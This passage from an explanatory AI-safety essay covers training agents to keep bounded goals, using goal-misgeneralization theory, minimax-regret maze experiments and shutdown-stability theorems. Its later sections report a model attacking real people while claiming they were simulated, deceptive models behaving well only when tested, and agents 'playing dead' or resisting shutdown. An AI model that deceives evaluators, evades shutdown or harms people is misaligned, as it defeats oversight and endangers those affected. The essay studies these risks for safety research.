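With the cap alone, this update makes the attempt at 100 widgets more probable, because the attempt that stopped at 15 lowered the average so much. Making 100 scores below average only once attempts that stop too early are rare. The extra charge penalizes excess from the start. It also gives an uncertain agent more reason to stop, because making another widget is worthwhile only if the chance that the order is still unfilled exceeds 50.5%, compared with 1% under the cap alone.

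Even a large error may fail to move the bound. Suppose we train the network from the gradient calculation, w · min(x, b), on examples from 1 to 100 widgets whose correct value is min(x, 20). If it starts with w = 1 and b = 50, gradient descent with small steps lowers b to 20. If b starts at 1,000, its gradient is zero on every example, because none of them reaches 1,000. Training instead lowers w to about 0.29 and leaves b at 1,000. The network now fits the data badly and still gives higher values to more widgets, up to 1,000. Larger networks can correct such an error in other ways, but the designers would have to check that training had done so.

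### When revealing situations are rare

Most episodes in a realistic training run would not offer a surplus. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* analyses what happens when only a small share α of training consists of situations where the true goal and a *proxy* lead to different behaviour. A proxy is an unintended goal that usually leads to the same behaviour as the true goal. The paper calls each possible situation a level.

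A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a return under the true goal that is more than C below the best possible. Suppose the true goal has the intended bound and the proxy has no bound. Then an episode with capacity for 10 is non-distinguishing, and an episode with capacity for 100 is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.8.

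The paper's first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return. No real training run finds the exact maximum, so the theorem allows any policy within some tolerance ε of it, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly. The proof constructs a policy that loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the rest, so its average loss in training is at most α. If a share β of deployment levels is C-distinguishing, the same policy loses more than βC there. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but how likely training is to find it depends on inductive bias.

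The widget agent can do worse than this because surplus widgets lower its score so little. Making 100 widgets instead of 20 loses about 4% of the range of possible scores. With a tolerance of 1%, an agent with no bound is therefore good enough even if almost a quarter of all episodes have capacity for 100. With the extra penalty, the agent loses the whole range in each such episode, so it is good enough only if at most 1% of episodes have that capacity.

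The second theorem replaces the average with the worst case. A policy's *regret* on a level is the gap between its return and the best possible return there. *Minimax expected regret* means choosing the policy with the lowest expected regret when an adversary picks the worst mixture of levels for each policy. The theorem is that any policy whose worst-case expected regret is within ε of that minimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels.

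An agent that can observe which level it is in could in principle act optimally in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. In widget training, an agent with no bound has a regret of 0.8 at capacity 100, even if only one episode in a million offers that much capacity. An agent that meets a tolerance of 0.1 can make at most 30 widgets there.

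The adversary has to maximise regret rather than simply minimise reward. An adversary that minimised the widget agent's reward would choose episodes with no capacity, where every agent scores zero and learns nothing. The researchers tried a reward-minimising adversary in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the mazes the adversary kept had no route to the cheese, and the trained agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

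The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose. If the highest capacity it can choose is 100, the guarantee does not apply to an episode with capacity for 5,000. Amin and Singh's results on choosing environments to reveal a goal also depend on which environments are available.

### Mazes with cheese, keys and chests

The researchers tested both approaches in three grid games.

- In *Cheese in the Corner*, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing mazes and can be anywhere in the others. The proxy is going to the corner.
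- In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is going to the dish. The agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn.
- *Keys and Chests* is the game described earlier. The proxy values keys for their own sake, and the distinguishing mazes have surplus keys.

Ordinary training drew mazes from a fixed mixture. Across runs, the share of distinguishing mazes ranged from 0.001% to 10%, and the researchers also tested 0% and 100%. In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, agents pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that failed were still competent, since they did well in ordinary mazes and were good at reaching the proxy in distinguishing ones.

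These thresholds depend on the training setup. When the researchers gave the agent only one copy of the dish's position, ordinary training became fairly reliable even with very few distinguishing mazes. Longer training also helped a little. With 0.1% distinguishing mazes in Cheese on a Dish, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued past 200 million steps. With smaller shares of distinguishing mazes, even 1.5 billion steps did not achieve what most adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

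The adversarial methods keep a store of mazes on which the agent's estimated regret is high, and train on those more often. A more advanced version also randomly edits the stored mazes, so one rare distinguishing maze can produce many more. All of these methods succeeded in Cheese in the Corner when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing. The strongest combination, which edited mazes and calculated regret exactly, worked in all three games at every share above zero, including 0.001%. When the share was zero, it worked only if the edits could turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one, for instance by moving the cheese.

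Exact regret is rarely available, because it requires knowing the best possible return. The practical alternative is to estimate the best return as the highest the agent has achieved on the level. This failed in Keys and Chests because agents seldom did well by chance in mazes with few chests. The estimates for those mazes were therefore too low, and the adversary neglected them even though they were the ones that mattered. Ordinary training then did better than the method with edits.

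An agent with no bound could cause the same error in widget training. If it makes 100 widgets every time, the highest return on record and its current return are both 19, so its estimated regret is zero. No recorded run stops at 20, which would have scored 19.8. The designers can calculate the best score here because they wrote the cap, but they could not do this so easily for a task like running a company.

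An earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues is consistent with this. In CoinRun, a platform game, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. They trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it with the coin placed at random. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the right. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin much less often, and a larger share reduced the misses further.

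Small shares of revealing situations corrected the goal in several games, though the share needed varied about tenfold. The amount of reward lost by pursuing the wrong goal does not seem to explain this variation. Cheese in the Corner and the game with keys both needed 10%, even though a mouse that ignores the cheese gets no reward and a mouse with too many keys still gets most of its reward.

### Bounds that nobody can safely test

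*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that designers can train on distinguishing levels once they identify them, and that they have a reliable reward there. These assumptions match the conditions for correcting a bound. The paper says that if every level accessible before deployment is non-distinguishing, preventing goal misgeneralization may require different assumptions.

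If a system makes eighty surplus widgets in training, the designers can scrap them. To train a bound on power or resources the same way, they may have to give the system a real opportunity to gain more control than they want it to have. If the system takes that opportunity, it may be able to prevent the update that would have corrected it. Outside a simulation, an adversary that searches for high regret would increase this danger, because it would look for the opportunities that the system abuses most.

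The reward also has to penalise excess, which requires the designers to recognise it, and the paper notes that reward functions may be wrong in just these unusual cases. An agent that runs a business and is rewarded for profit would score more for acquiring a monopoly, as in the row of the table where all 100 widgets earn reward. Developers may also not much want to change this. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that AI companies would not train against excessive effort, because persistent agents are more profitable.

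As an alternative, the paper mentions training an agent to detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do, even though asking has some downside. The widget agent would then ask before making its eleventh widget. Designers can train this habit safely in many unfamiliar but harmless situations. The habit helps with an unreached bound only if the agent recognises the opportunity as unfamiliar and still asks when much more is at stake.

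Designers can simulate abundance, or offer real surpluses of things that do little harm, such as small sums of money or a few extra machines. Both produce a training signal, but neither exactly matches the situation that matters, in which the system has a real surplus of something that could do serious harm.

### Beyond the new edge

However far training is extended, some situations remain outside it. Suppose a system is trained with a capped reward in situations where it can make up to 100 items. The goal "stop at 20" fits the data, but so does "stop at 20 unless there is capacity for more than 100, and then make as many as possible". More episodes of the same kind cannot distinguish the two goals.

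Extending the data to 100 widgets still makes a bounded goal more likely. Before the extension, value rose steadily up to the edge of the data, so a network that continued in a straight line would have no bound. Now value is flat from 20 to 100 widgets, and the same tendency would keep it flat beyond 100. An unbounded goal, rather than a bounded one, now requires a sudden change just outside the data.

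Maze experiments suggest that modestly extending the range of training situations may not be enough. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with cheese placed at random inside a region near one corner. Agents trained with a larger region did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports a similar test, in which the mazes that distinguished seeking cheese from seeking the corner had cheese only in a square around that corner. Ordinary training did badly for every size of square, while adversarial training sometimes worked. Some trained agents also handled particular cheese positions badly despite doing well with others.

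Mathematics can guarantee some continuity in an agent's behavior beyond the situations covered in training. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that is safe in one setting remains safe in a similar one. They count an agent as safe if it eventually shuts down, which they represent as reaching a set of states that it cannot leave.

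Their first result concerns agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal shuts down within N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down within N + 1 steps. Two settings are similar if their rewards and the consequences of actions are close, now and later.

The result also requires that no other state closely resemble shutdown. Otherwise, the agent could "play dead" by entering a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but allows escape. The researchers construct a case where an arbitrarily small change to the setting creates such a state, and no nearly optimal policy ever shuts down.

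The second result covers a fixed policy, such as a language model, whose outputs change at a limited rate as its inputs change. For small enough changes to the setting, the probability of shutdown falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

(1 − λ)⁻¹ · (1 + (1 − λ)⁻¹) · n,

where n is the number of safe states and λ is close to 1 if the agent tends to run for a long time before it shuts down. With one safe state, the multiplier is 6 for λ = 0.5 and 10,100 for λ = 0.99. In the latter case, a change of size 0.0001 already allows a fall of more than 1, so the formula rules nothing out.

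Gunter and colleagues warn that the changes their theorems cover may be too small to matter in practice. They also note that an agent could resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe. The first result is further limited when applied to a bound because it assumes that the agent's goal is known. The second does not assume this, but an increase in capacity from 100 to 5,000 is unlikely to count as a small change.

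### From one quantity to another

An agent that has learned to stop at 20 widgets may not stop at 20 gadgets. If every order in training was for 20, it may not even stop at 30 widgets when the order is for 30. The designers can deal with the second problem by varying the size of the order, so that the order, rather than the number 20, predicts the reward. Varying the product as well would favour a more general rule, such as stopping when the job is done.

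In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, advice about ethics reduced blackmail, which gives some reason to expect that such rules can carry over to situations outside training. But the quantities that worry people most, such as influence over people, are the hardest for designers to vary. An agent could learn from thousands of harmless examples to stop once it has enough widgets, money or computing time, without any of those examples covering influence. It might then treat influence as another resource with a sensible limit, or as something that helps with every job, so that more is always useful.

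### When a system recognises the simulation

Training in simulated abundance can set a bound that holds in real abundance only if the system treats the two alike. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, described earlier, 43% of transcripts contained signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice. cheema notes that the figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%.

How often a model considers that it might be in a test also depends on the type of test. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The figure rose sharply in tests of shutdown resistance and in tasks with high autonomy, which closely resemble a simulated offer of power.

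The main danger is the strategic agent described earlier, which stops at 20 in training only so that it reaches deployment unchanged. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could do the same in evaluations, appearing harmless when it recognises the test and acting differently once deployed. Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that no result inside the simulation would expose such an agent.

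Models also mistake real situations for simulated ones. During a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. A model with this habit might learn restraint in simulations and still take too much in reality, because it had convinced itself that the surplus was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons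 that the setting is simulated.

Designers have two partial answers. They can use small but real surpluses, which a model will find to be real if it examines them closely. They can also compare the model's internal representations of training and deployment, which partly measures the difference it perceives between them. Gunter and colleagues expect more capable models to represent the two more differently.

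### Whether the result would be a surface patch

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that an expensive international effort to build many environments that penalise an AI for doing too much would get "something like a surface patch". They allow that the system might be lazy to some extent and not just playing a role. But they argue that the laziness would not last once developers pushed the system far enough to cure cancer, or once it began to reflect on and modify itself.

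The game experiments are evidence against the claim that training cannot replace a wrong goal at all, but the argument here does not need a claim that strong. Training on a few levels that exposed the wrong goal made agents seek the coin or the cheese in new layouts, which memorising those levels would not have done. But these agents were small, could not reflect on their goals and were not made much more capable after the correction. The blind spots in the mazes also show that a good average result can hide places where the correction did not work.

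Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is therefore still open, but part of what they fear could happen to a widget agent even if it never reflects. Suppose the designers teach it to stop at 20, then train it for harder work with larger capacities and an uncapped reward. As explained earlier, such a reward pushes a learned bound upwards, so training would tend to remove even a bound that had become part of all the agent's planning. To protect the bound, the designers would have to give the agent chances to produce a surplus, without rewarding it for doing so, at every later stage of training.
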